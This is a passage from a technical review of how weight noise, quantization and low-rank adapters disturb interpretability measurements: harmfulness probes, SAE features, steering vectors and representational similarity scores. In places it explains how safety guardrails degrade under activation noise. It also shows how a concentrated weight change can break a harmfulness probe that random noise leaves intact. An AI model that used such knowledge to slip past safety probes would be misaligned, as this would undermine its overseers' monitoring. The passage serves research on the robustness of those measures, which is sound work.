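This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a real layer contains several noisy matrices and the error it passes on is probably related to the error already in the stream. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost three for the same model and the same noise, so it is better to measure drift at the layer of interest than to predict it from σ.

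### Weights, activations and fresh draws

Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations, rather than the weights, of several open models, including Llama and Gemma models, and found that harmful output rose by up to 30%. This tests how much disturbance a computation tolerates while it runs. It doesn't show the effect of changing the weights, because noise redrawn for each token or prompt doesn't correspond to any single altered model.

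A researcher can draw the weight noise *E* once and run every prompt through the same altered model, which somebody could save and use. The alternative is to draw a new *E* for each prompt, which doesn't produce a single reusable model.

Similarity scores depend strongly on whether the noise is drawn once or afresh for each input. With one fixed draw, the noise changes the difference between two outputs by σ*s* · *E*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ), which is small when the inputs are alike. With fresh draws, the errors are unrelated, and the difference changes by about √2 · σ*s*√*m*‖*x*‖ however alike the inputs are. If two inputs differ by 20% of their length, the error relative to the difference between their outputs is about σ for a fixed draw and 7σ for fresh draws. Fresh draws therefore make the distances between similar prompts look much more fragile than they would be in any one altered model.

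The choice between a fixed draw and fresh draws affects how the harmfulness probe fails. Each input is the average over all prompts plus a remainder specific to that prompt. With a fixed draw, the average part shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, which leaves the AUC unchanged but moves the scores relative to a fixed threshold. If the average accounts for 90% of the squared length of a typical input, this common shift is typically three times as large as the part that varies between prompts. With fresh draws, each prompt's score moves independently, which blurs the ranking and lowers the AUC but produces no common shift. A study that used fresh draws could easily miss the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found after model updates.

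### Variation between draws

Each fixed draw of noise at a given σ gives a different altered model. How much the results differ between draws depends on what the researcher measures.

The overall size of the error hardly varies between draws of the noise. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, the squared length of *Ex* is a sum of 4,096 independent terms, so its standard deviation is only √(2/4096), or about 2%, of its mean. But the error along a probe's weight vector *w* is a single Gaussian number, which may be close to zero in one draw and twice its typical size in the next. It is as likely to raise the probe's scores as to lower them. Two noisy models can therefore have almost the same residual drift even though the probe flags far too many benign prompts on one and almost none on the other.

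This calculation covers one noisy layer. In a full model, later layers may amplify errors in a few sensitive directions, so drift scores could vary by more than 2%. Even so, a probe's behaviour should generally vary more between noise draws than an overall similarity score does.

Averaging the shifts over many draws can hide them, because positive and negative shifts cancel. The spread of the shifts, or the share of draws in which the probe fails, is more informative. More prompts can't replace more draws, since 1,000 prompts through one noisy model still test only one draw. Even if a probe passes its test in 20 draws out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

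### A noise sweep on 16 language models

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju applied Gaussian noise at levels from 0.01 to 0.50 to the weights of 16 causal language models, from SmolLM-135M to Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model read four sets of 50 prompts written by other language models: factual statements, scene descriptions, requests for explanations and casual conversation. Raju averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each prompt, scaled them to length one and compared the clean and noisy versions. The values below are means over the 16 models and four prompt sets.

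| Noise level σ | Procrustes drift | RDM drift | CKA drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.074 |
| 0.15 | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.146 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.361 | 0.238 |
| 0.30 | 0.362 | 0.630 | 0.380 |
| 0.40 | 0.396 | 0.714 | 0.432 |
| 0.50 | 0.414 | 0.716 | 0.430 |

RDM drift rises most steeply between noise levels of 0.15 and 0.30 and almost stops rising above 0.40. Raju writes that all scores increased monotonically with the size of the perturbation, but mean CKA drift falls very slightly at the last increase in noise. The drop matters only as a sign that the scores have stopped responding to additional noise.

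It is less obvious why the drift values level off so far below 1, the value expected for unrelated activations. At the highest noise level, the distances between prompts still have a rank correlation of 0.28 with the original distances. This may be because even a badly damaged model applies the same function to every prompt, so prompts that share words still get similar activations. The same average could also arise if the noise scrambled some models completely and left others partly intact. Raju doesn't report separate curves for each model or the spread between noise draws, so the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a drift value near the plateau is a poor guide to how much noise was added.

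The sweep is more useful as a reference for Raju's results on instruction tuning, where RDM drift averaged 1.96 times CKA drift. Random noise also produces a gap, with RDM drift 1.5 to 1.7 times CKA drift at every noise level in the table. Raju does not make this comparison, but it suggests that much of the average gap after tuning may come from how the two scores respond to any change. It doesn't explain the Llama models' ratio of 5.23 after instruction tuning.

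### Where Raju's noise entered

Raju gives the values of σ but not the scale *s*, the tensors that received noise or the number of draws. Other descriptions of this work are not fully consistent about where the noise is added. *Geometric Stability* calls the related test on sentence-embedding models "parameter noise injection", which suggests noise on the weights, but the documentation for Raju's Shesha software library illustrates noise-induced drift by passing noisy data through an unchanged model.

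Raju probably did not add noise with *s* = 1 to every weight. With that noise, σ = 0.01 would have changed a typical matrix with 4,096 inputs by about 64%, and a Procrustes drift of only 1.9% after such a change is hard to believe. Fresh noise on each activation also seems unlikely, because it should push drift towards 1 as σ grows, and the drift plateaus instead.

Weight noise in proportion to each tensor's standard deviation fits better. At low noise, the Procrustes drift is about 1.9σ, close to the residual-stream estimate of 2σ for 32 layers. But this is weak evidence, because the best rotation can absorb part of the error and other set-ups might give a similar slope. The published descriptions don't settle the question. Until someone checks the experiment's code, readers can use the shape of the curve and the ratios between scores, but they can't safely compare σ = 0.05 in this table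 with σ = 0.05 in another study.

### Noise on quantized code models

In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used weight noise to test whether quantization makes code-writing models more fragile. They added Gaussian or uniform noise to the weights of original and quantized models from four families (LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder), with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, and checked whether the generated programs passed their tests. The quantized models generally withstood more noise than the originals.

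This is surprising, since quantization has already moved the weights once. Rounding could explain part of the effect. If software rounds a noisy weight back to the quantized grid, any noise smaller than half a grid step disappears, while the original model keeps all of its noise. The comparison is fair only if the remaining noise is the same size in both models.

A robustness score can also favour the quantized model. Fang and colleagues propose dividing the original model's drop in pass rate by the quantized model's drop, so a score above 1 means that the quantized model lost less. Suppose noise lowers the original model's pass rate from 50% to 30% and the quantized model's from 40% to 24%. The score is 20/16 = 1.25, although both models lost 40% of their successes. The score therefore doesn't fully account for different starting points, although Fang and colleagues say that it accounts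 for them.

The study describes the noise as a draw from a Gaussian with variance σ², added to the weights. Read literally, this means *s* = 1. An original model and its quantized copy have similar weights, so the same σ adds similar relative noise to both, but this may not hold for a small and a large model. Wider models tend to have smaller weights, so the same σ would disturb them more. The study measures only the programs that the models write, so it doesn't show whether a probe or an SAE feature would survive the same noise.

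### What random change can stand in for

Repeating a measurement at several noise levels gives a dose-response curve, which can show whether a probe declines gradually or fails suddenly. If the model's performance is also recorded at each level, as in Raju's sweep on embedding models, the results can show whether the probe fails before the model does. A probe that fails only once the model produces nonsense has passed a reasonable test, but if it fails while the model still works normally, it is probably too fragile to support a general claim.

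Researchers can also use noise as a baseline for other changes by testing whether quantization or an adapter disturbs a measurement more than random noise of comparable size. They cannot infer an adapter's effect from the noise result alone, because a structured change may be concentrated, while noise of the same size is spread out.

In a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a change that responds to only one input direction and writes to only one output direction can move a probe's score much further than Gaussian noise of equal total size. On a random input, the two changes produce errors of about the same length. On an input along the chosen direction, the concentrated change produces an error 64 times as long as the noise does. If its output also lies along the harmfulness probe's weight vector, the whole error reaches the probe, compared with typically 1/64 of the error from noise, so the probe's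 score moves 64 × 64 = 4,096 times as far. Training is unlikely to produce perfect alignment, but even a small fraction of it could break a probe that had survived every draw of noise.

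## Post-training quantization, and which measurements it disturbs

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a trained model without training it further. Like Gaussian noise, it changes almost every weight a little, but the size of each change depends on the weights and the rounding method.

### Rounding one row of weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest (RTN). A weight matrix has one row for each of the layer's outputs, and RTN usually gives each row its own evenly spaced grid. With *b* bits, the largest whole number on the grid is *q* = 2^(*b*−1) − 1, and the step between neighbouring grid points is

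*s* = (largest absolute weight in the row)/*q*.

Each weight *w* then becomes *s* · round(*w*/*s*).

With 4 bits, *q* is 7. Take a row of six weights whose largest is 0.70, so the step is 0.10.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Stored integer | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounded weight | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
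| Error | 0 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The perturbation size is 7.8%. With 8 bits, *q* is 127, the step shrinks to 0.0055 and the perturbation size falls to 0.4%. Each bit removed roughly doubles the error. In Gemma-2-2B, Duan measured average relative weight errors of 1.2% at 8 bits, 2.4% at 7, 4.9% at 6, 10.0% at 5 and 21.4% at 4.

A single large weight makes the grid coarser for the whole row. If the first weight were 2.10 instead of 0.70, the step would be 0.30, and three of the other five weights would round to zero. The total error on those five would roughly double.

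### How common methods limit the damage

LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit method, keeps 16-bit arithmetic for the few dimensions with unusually large activations and uses 8-bit integers for the rest. An 8-bit grid wide enough to cover the large activations would be too coarse for the others.

NF4 is a 4-bit format for weights that roughly follow a bell curve. Its 16 levels are close together near zero, where most weights lie, and further apart at the extremes. Each small block of weights has its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own block. In the row above, the NF4 levels just above zero would be about 0.056 and 0.113, so the weight of 0.04 would be rounded to 0.056 instead of zero, but there would be no level between 0.51 and 0.70.

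GPTQ and AWQ both use a sample of text, called calibration data, to find out which errors matter. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for earlier errors. In the worked row, for example, rounding lowers the fourth weight by 0.04 and raises the sixth by 0.04. These errors cancel if the inputs to the two weights are always equal, but add up if one input is always the negative of the other.

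AWQ identifies inputs that tend to be large, because an error in a weight changes the output more when the weight multiplies a large input. It scales up the weights for those inputs before rounding and scales down the inputs to match, which usually gives these weights a smaller relative error.

### A fixed error, unevenly spread

Rounding the same weights twice with the same settings gives the same result, so repeating quantization doesn't produce a new sample the way drawing new noise does. Testing more prompts makes it clearer whether the harmfulness probe keeps its false-positive rate on a given 4-bit model, but doesn't show what would happen with another method, or with GPTQ and different calibration text. To see how much results vary, a researcher has to change the method, the settings or the model.

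RTN error is also distributed differently from Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise at a fixed level gives every weight in a tensor the same expected error size, but a few weights get a large error. RTN error never exceeds half a quantization step. It is zero for the largest weight in each row and often largest, relative to the weight, for the smallest weights, many of which round to zero. Rows with an outlier get a coarser grid than rows without one, so some outputs of a layer are much noisier than others.

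Many researchers simulate quantization by rounding the weights, converting them back to floating point and running the model with standard software. Deployed systems instead store packed integers and use special multiplication routines, called kernels. In a weight-only scheme such as NF4, the kernel converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, so a careful simulation should give nearly the same activations as the deployed system.

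Weight-and-activation schemes also round the activations while the model runs. This adds error that depends on the input, which a simulation that rounds only the weights omits. LLM.int8() normally rounds activations too, although *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) describes its 8-bit condition, which uses LLM.int8(), as weight-only.

### Damage by bits, method and model size

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized ten models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 11 benchmarks. They report retention, the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that the quantized model keeps. The table gives their retention averages for the Qwen3 family under GPTQ.

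| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Quantizing to 4 or 3 bits degrades small models much more than large ones. A measurement may therefore fail in a 4-bit Pythia-70M because the model itself has degraded, and we can infer little from that failure about a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters.

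The quantization method matters most below 4 bits. From 4 to 3 bits, retention fell by a median of 43.7 percentage points with RTN, compared with 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR, which keeps some sensitive weights at higher precision. At 4 bits the differences were smaller and less predictable. AWQ had lower retention than RTN on five of the six models quantized with both.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the error inside the models, using a signal-to-noise ratio: the energy (sum of squares) of the original values divided by the energy of the error. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio for the output of a single matrix splits into three parts:

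signal-to-noise ratio = *M* + *S* − *N*.

*M* is the size of the weights relative to their rounding error. *S* measures how strongly the original weights amplify the inputs, and *N* measures how strongly the rounding error amplifies them. In the worked row, equal inputs to weights 4 and 6 would lower *N* because their rounding errors would cancel.

Removing bits mainly lowers *M*, and changing the prompts changes *S* and *N*. The same 3-bit models had a lower ratio on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, than on ordinary text, mostly because *N* was larger. The drift measured in a quantized model can therefore depend on which prompts a perturbation study uses.

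Errors then pass from layer to layer. If *R* is the squared relative error that enters a layer, *Q* the new error from that layer's own rounding and *G* the factor by which the layer amplifies what it receives, the error that leaves is approximately

*GR* + *Q*.

The earlier estimate for a plain chain of noisy layers assumed that *G* is 1 everywhere. In 3-bit Qwen3 models, inherited error soon outweighed new error. The smaller models amplified the inherited error through many of their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it slightly.

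A total over all dimensions can hide this. When Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the signal-to-noise ratio of a typical dimension correctly predicted, in 88% to 89% of pairs, which model kept more of its accuracy. The ratio of total signal energy to total error energy was right in 48% of pairs, no better than chance. A few high-energy dimensions can dominate these totals, as they can dominate CKA.

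### SAE features from 8 bits to 4

Duan looked at individual SAE features. Duan simulated RTN quantization in the attention and feed-forward matrices of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, leaving the embeddings and normalization layers unchanged. Duan kept each SAE frozen and ran the original and quantized versions of each model on the same tokens from Wikipedia articles, about 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.

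As before, an active feature survived if its activity before rounding correlated above 0.9 with its activity after. Duan counted it as degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it was below 0.5. Duan applied Pythia's SAE at layer 4, where 5,688 features were active.

| Bits | Pythia, survived | Pythia, damaged | Gemma, survived | Gemma, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
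| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features failed the survival test, but none was damaged. Their activity still resembled the original, though less closely. At 7 bits, Gemma predicted the text slightly better than before quantization, so checking prediction quality alone would not have revealed the change in its features.

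As a null test, Duan compared the 16-bit Pythia with itself on the same tokens and got a feature correlation of 1.0000. This rules out errors in the comparison code, but because the model was unchanged, it doesn't show how far a harmless change would move the features.

The survival rate varies little between samples of text. On three random samples of 100,000 tokens, between 63.0% and 64.4% of Pythia's features survived at 6 bits. The rate depends more on the threshold for survival, falling from 80.1% at a threshold of 0.8 to 44.4% at 0.95.

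Feature survival depends even more on the layer. At Pythia's layer 2, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Duan presents the additional layer as evidence that the result isn't specific to one site. The trend has the same direction at both layers, but the layer 2 results alone would suggest that 6-bit rounding leaves SAE features almost intact.

The Gemma figures call for more caution because the model may not have been working normally, in which case its features may have been abnormal too. Before any rounding, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 459, against 68 for the far smaller Pythia. The two models split text into different tokens, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is oddly large. Duan fed Gemma blocks of only 256 tokens, which explains part of the gap, but a separate test with a window of 2,048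 tokens still gave a perplexity of 46.

Duan also used a simple classifier to predict which features survive 6-bit rounding from four statistics of the original model. Its cross-validated AUC was 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor. In Pythia, 13% of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 96% of the quarter with the highest. In Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%.

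Rarity had the largest coefficient in the classifier, and rarer features survived better once the other statistics were held constant. This sounds surprising, but one of those statistics is the feature's mean activation over all tokens, including those where it is silent. If two features have the same overall mean, the rarer one must be stronger when it fires. The coefficient may therefore largely reflect strength again. (Duan warns against reading it causally but doesn't give this explanation.)

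Duan also compared rounding with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning 17.5% of the weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma raised perplexity by roughly as much as 6-bit rounding did. The overlap between the features that failed under each method (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. If failures under the two methods had been independent, the overlap would have been about 0.24 and 0.37. Pruning made more Gemma features fail than rounding did, so Gemma's overlap could not have been much higher than 0.79. Almost every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

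### Weak features would fail first anyway

A very simple model explains much of this. Suppose a feature's activity has variance *S* across tokens, and rounding adds an unrelated error with variance *N*. The squared relative error is then *N*/*S*, and the formula given earlier for correlation-like scores becomes

correlation = 1/√(1 + *N*/*S*).

The correlation falls below 0.9 when *N*/*S* exceeds 1/0.81 − 1, or about 0.23, and below 0.5 when *N*/*S* exceeds 3. Weak features therefore lose more correlation than strong ones even if rounding adds the same error to every feature. If that error has a variance of 1, a feature with variance 10 has a correlation of 0.95 and survives. One with variance 4 just fails, at 0.89, and one with variance 0.3 counts as damaged, at 0.48.

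Duan gives a similar explanation in words, and several of the results fit it. Features with high peaks survive, and failure is gradual. Pruning changes the weights in a different way but affects the same features, as any disturbance of similar size should under this explanation.

The formula also predicts how quickly features get worse. Removing two bits makes the rounding error about four times as large, so *N* grows about 16-fold, which is close to the 13-fold increase that lowers a correlation from 0.9 to 0.5. The share of features below 0.5 should therefore roughly equal the share that was below 0.9 with two more bits. Duan's figures can be used to check this, though the paper doesn't do so.

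| | Pythia, below 0.9 | Pythia, below 0.5 two bits later | Gemma, below 0.9 | Gemma, below 0.5 two bits later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 6 bits | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 to 5 bits | 13.7% | 12.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| 6 to 4 bits | 37.6% | 37.7% | 48.7% | 54.7% |

The prediction is very accurate for Pythia. For Gemma it is roughly right only in the last row, so another factor must affect the other rows. One possible cause is the SAE, which outputs zero for a feature until its input passes a threshold. A tiny change can switch a feature near its threshold on or off, and the formula doesn't account for this.

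Depth alone doesn't explain the difference between Pythia's layers either. By the formula, *N*/*S* for the median feature at 6 bits is about 11 times as large at layer 4 as at layer 2. If each layer added the same amount of new error, it would only have doubled. The layers in between may amplify the error, as in the small Qwen3 models, or the SAE at layer 4 may have weaker features.

The study has no random-noise control. A researcher could add Gaussian noise to the same matrices, scale it until the residual error at layer 12 matches that of 6-bit rounding, and count the surviving features again. If the same features failed at about the same rate, the result would reflect how weak features respond to any disturbance of that size. If some features failed under rounding but survived the noise, that would be evidence of an effect specific to quantization.

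Pruning is only a partial substitute because Duan matched it to rounding by perplexity, not by the size of the error, and because rounding also sets the smallest weights to zero. For now, the evidence better supports a claim about weak features than one about quantization.

Measurements that pool many features or neurons look more stable. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that after half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B were pruned, SAEs trained on the original models reconstructed the pruned models' activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the pruned models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization hardly changed the number of dead neurons, which stay close to zero on every input.

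Neither result contradicts Duan's, because strong features contribute most to a reconstruction and a neuron can become noisier without becoming inactive. Slightly blurred features might still cause problems in combination. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) suggests this as an untested explanation for why heavily quantized models lose the definitions of rare words.

### Steering vectors under INT8 and NF4

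Quantization should disturb a steering vector built from averages less than it disturbs a single weak feature. Bhandari and Wade used difference-of-means vectors, which are made by subtracting the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative ones. An error that affects both sets equally cancels in the subtraction, and errors that vary from text to text partly average out.

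They built a separate vector at each precision from the same texts for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The INT8 vectors had cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 with their 16-bit counterparts (angles of 8.5° to 3.6°). For NF4, the cosines were 0.945 to 0.990 (19.1° to 8.1°). Llama's vectors moved most under NF4 and Gemma's least.

Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so all these vectors clearly point the same way. But 19° isn't negligible. It is within the 17° to 35° range that Tsatsos measured for a safety direction after much more extensive training, and it gives the turned vector a component perpendicular to the original equal to a third of its length. Judging these angles would also require knowing how far a 16-bit vector turns when researchers build it from different texts.

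These vectors were refitted after quantization, so the cosines don't directly show how well a vector from the 16-bit model steers the 4-bit one. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested this with a related kind of steering and found favourable results.

Bhandari and Wade then asked whether steering does more harm in a quantized model. The same steering strength α can have a stronger effect in one model than in another, so they compared the harm when the effects were equal. In each model, they increased α until the sentiment of the generated text had changed by a set amount, usually half the largest change seen in the 16-bit model, and measured the resulting drop in accuracy on GSM8K.

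In the 16-bit models, steering caused a loss of 2 to 5 percentage points. Averaged over three models (all but Gemma), the loss was 1.0 point smaller under INT8, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. This interval lies within the 3-point margin that Bhandari and Wade had set in advance for calling two losses equivalent. Under NF4 the loss was 1.7 points smaller, but the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger, too wide to establish equivalence. They treat both results as descriptive because they had completed only three of the 12 planned combinations of model and behaviour.

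They also tried to steer the length of the models' reasoning, but the matching procedure did not work for length. Strong steering made the models stop at once or run on to the length limit, and the procedure counted some of these failures as the effect to be matched. They make no confirmatory claim about the side effects of steering length.

Quantization did far more harm to Mistral than steering did. Without any steering, its GSM8K accuracy was 0.545 at 16 bits, 0.480 under INT8 and 0.365 under NF4, so NF4 cost it a third of its correct answers. A separate set of runs gave nearly the same drop. The other three models lost 2 to 5 points under NF4. (The paper says that they varied by less than four, but its own figures for Gemma are 0.817 and 0.767.)

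Mistral's arithmetic collapsed under NF4, which affects the matched-effect comparison. Steering appeared to lower Mistral's score 8 points less under NF4 than at 16 bits, probably in part because the quantized model had fewer correct answers to lose. The collapse also shows that a steering vector's direction reveals little about the rest of the model, since Mistral's NF4 vectors kept cosines of at least 0.945.

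### Similarity scores at INT8 and INT4

Raju also quantized the 16 language models from the noise sweep and ran the same prompts through them. An appendix table in *The Geometric Canary* gives these averages.

| | RDM drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| INT4 (NF4) | 6.2% | 4.2% | 9.7% |

The main text reports smaller RDM drifts of 0.74% for INT8 and 3.6% for INT4, for what appears to be the same experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so anyone who cites a figure should say where in the paper it comes from.

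Raju's noise sweep allows a rough consistency check. Interpolating between its rows shows that the appendix's INT8 values match Gaussian noise at a level of about 0.03 on all three scores, and its INT4 values match a level of about 0.06. The main text's RDM figures would correspond to levels of about 0.016 for INT8 and 0.04 for INT4, which do not fit the other two scores. This slightly favours the appendix, although the main text may draw on different runs. The appendix's match also means that quantization is hard to distinguish from random noise of a suitable size on these scores.

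Raju's Procrustes drift less than doubles from INT8 to INT4, which is harder to explain. In Duan's measurements, going from 8 to 4 bits with plain rounding made the error in Gemma's weights 18 times as large. *One Vector or Many?* also found a wider gap than Raju, with activations moving by 2% to 3% under INT8 and 7% to 11% under NF4. NF4's uneven grid and small blocks make it more accurate than plain 4-bit rounding, which accounts for some of the difference. If Raju's INT8 runs used LLM.int8(), they probably also include error from rounded activations, which weight-only NF4 doesn't have. The two settings would then differ in the kind of perturbation as well as the amount.

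## Low-rank adapters: random updates and trained ones

Gaussian noise and rounding change a weight matrix in nearly every direction. A low-rank adapter changes it in only a few directions, which are normally learned in training. Some perturbation studies instead use random, untrained low-rank matrices. Both kinds of experiment are called LoRA, but only those with trained adapters test the effects of fine-tuning.

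### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*.

If *W* has *d* inputs and *m* outputs, then *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns. The rank *r* is usually small, such as 8 or 16, and the researcher chooses the constant α. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, *A* and *B* together hold 65,536 numbers, which is 0.4% of the number in *W*.

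Call the rows of *A* *a*₁ to *a*ᵣ and the columns of *B* *b*₁ to *b*ᵣ. For an input *x*, the adapter adds

(α/*r*)[(*a*₁ · *x*)*b*₁ + … + (*a*ᵣ · *x*)*b*ᵣ]

to the layer's output. It reads the input along *r* directions and writes along *r* others. If the output goes straight into the residual stream that the harmfulness probe reads, the probe's score changes by (α/*r*) times the sum of the products (*a*ₖ · *x*)(*b*ₖ · *w*). An adapter therefore disturbs the probe most when prompts have large components along some *a*ₖ and the matching *b*ₖ points partly along *w*.

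Training normally starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. The product *BA* is then zero, so a model with a fresh adapter computes the same activations as the original. The first training step changes only *B*, because the gradient for *A* is multiplied by *B*, which is still zero. If *A* started at zero too, neither matrix would ever change. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) traces some training instability to the random start and shrinks the weights to compensate.

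QLoRA is a variant of LoRA that uses less memory. It first quantizes *W* to 4 bits, usually in the NF4 format, and then trains a 16-bit adapter. The resulting model differs from the original by the rounding error and the adapter's learned update. With either method, an operator can keep the adapter separate while the model runs, or merge it by adding the adapter's matrix product to *W* once and storing the sum.

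The useful measure of an adapter's effect on the weights is the perturbation size of the whole update, ‖(α/*r*)*BA*‖/‖*W*‖, for each matrix that has an adapter. The rank is a poor guide to this size. With α fixed, doubling *r* halves the multiplier α/*r*, while rank-stabilized LoRA, one of the variants in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), divides by √*r* instead. The separate sizes of *A* and *B* are also poor guides because, as Sastry, Johnson and De (2026) point out, doubling *B* and halving *A* leaves the product unchanged. They also describe a tendency towards rank collapse, in which the update effectively uses fewer directions than its nominal rank.

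### Raju's random adapters

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju applied what the paper calls LoRA modifications to the 16 language models from the noise sweep. One sweep varied the rank from 1 to 64 at an "initialization scale" of 0.01, and the other varied the scale from 0.001 to 0.1 at rank 8. Raju describes no training data, loss function or training steps. A standard untrained adapter would have caused no drift, so both factors must have contained non-zero values. From the description, they appear to have been random matrices, though only the experiment's code could confirm this.

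The last column of the table gives the drift we would expect if rank mattered only through the size of the update. A random *BA* is a sum of *r* independent rank-1 matrices of similar size, so their squared norms add and the norm of *BA* grows as √*r*, provided the multiplier in front stays fixed. Procrustes drift grows linearly with small errors, so the drift at rank *r* should be √*r* times the drift at rank 1.

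| Rank | RDM drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift | 0.017 × √rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 16 | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| 32 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| 64 | 0.153 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 0.136 |

The prediction is within about 10% at every rank except 4. The calculation, which is not Raju's, also suggests that Raju did not use the usual α/*r* scaling with a fixed α, because the norm and the drift would then have fallen as rank increased.

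Raju writes that drift increased monotonically with rank, but the values at rank 4 are higher than those at rank 8 on all three scores. A single badly damaged model could be responsible. If 15 of the 16 models drifted about as much as the neighbouring rows in the table suggest, the last one would have needed an RDM drift of roughly 0.57, a CKA drift of 0.46 and a Procrustes drift of 0.37, which are close to the averages that Raju reports under very heavy Gaussian noise. Several moderately damaged models would explain the anomaly equally well, and only results for each model could show which explanation is right.

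The second sweep varies the size directly. The calculated column shows what the Procrustes drift would be if it grew in exact proportion to the scale, taking the value at 0.01 as the reference.

| Initialization scale (rank 8) | Procrustes drift | Straight line (calculated) | RDM drift | CKA drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.005 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
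| 0.02 | 10.6% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.05 | 23.7% | 23.5% | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| 0.10 | 39.4% | 47.0% | 44.1% | 32.4% |

Between 0.005 and 0.02, doubling the scale roughly doubles the Procrustes drift. If Raju had drawn both *A* and *B* at the stated scale, their product would have quadrupled with each doubling, so the scale probably applies to only one of them. At the smallest scale, 0.001, the drift is about twice what it would be if it were proportional to scale, so some of it may come from a source other than the adapter, such as 16-bit arithmetic. A run at scale zero would show whether it does.

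Comparing the two sweeps tests more directly whether rank matters. If the scale does apply to one factor, a rank-32 update at 0.01 has the same expected norm as a rank-8 update at 0.02. At this matched norm, quadrupling the rank made almost no difference: the rank-32 and rank-8 drifts are 8.6% and 9.5% on the RDM score, 5.2% and 5.0% on CKA, and 10.2% and 10.6% on Procrustes distance.

However, random low-rank updates don't behave exactly like full-rank noise. The rank-64 update and Gaussian noise at a level of 0.10 have nearly the same Procrustes drift (13.9% and 14.1%), but the low-rank update has more RDM drift (15.3% versus 11.9%). At a Procrustes drift of about 39%, the noise has more RDM drift (71% versus 44%). Averages over 16 models can't show whether the low rank causes this or whether a few models fail much earlier than the rest.

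The larger updates also reduced the models' accuracy by between 5% and 18% at rank 64 or at a scale of 0.1. These figures are not estimates of the effect of fine-tuning at rank 64, because training determines both the size and the direction of an update.

### What training adds

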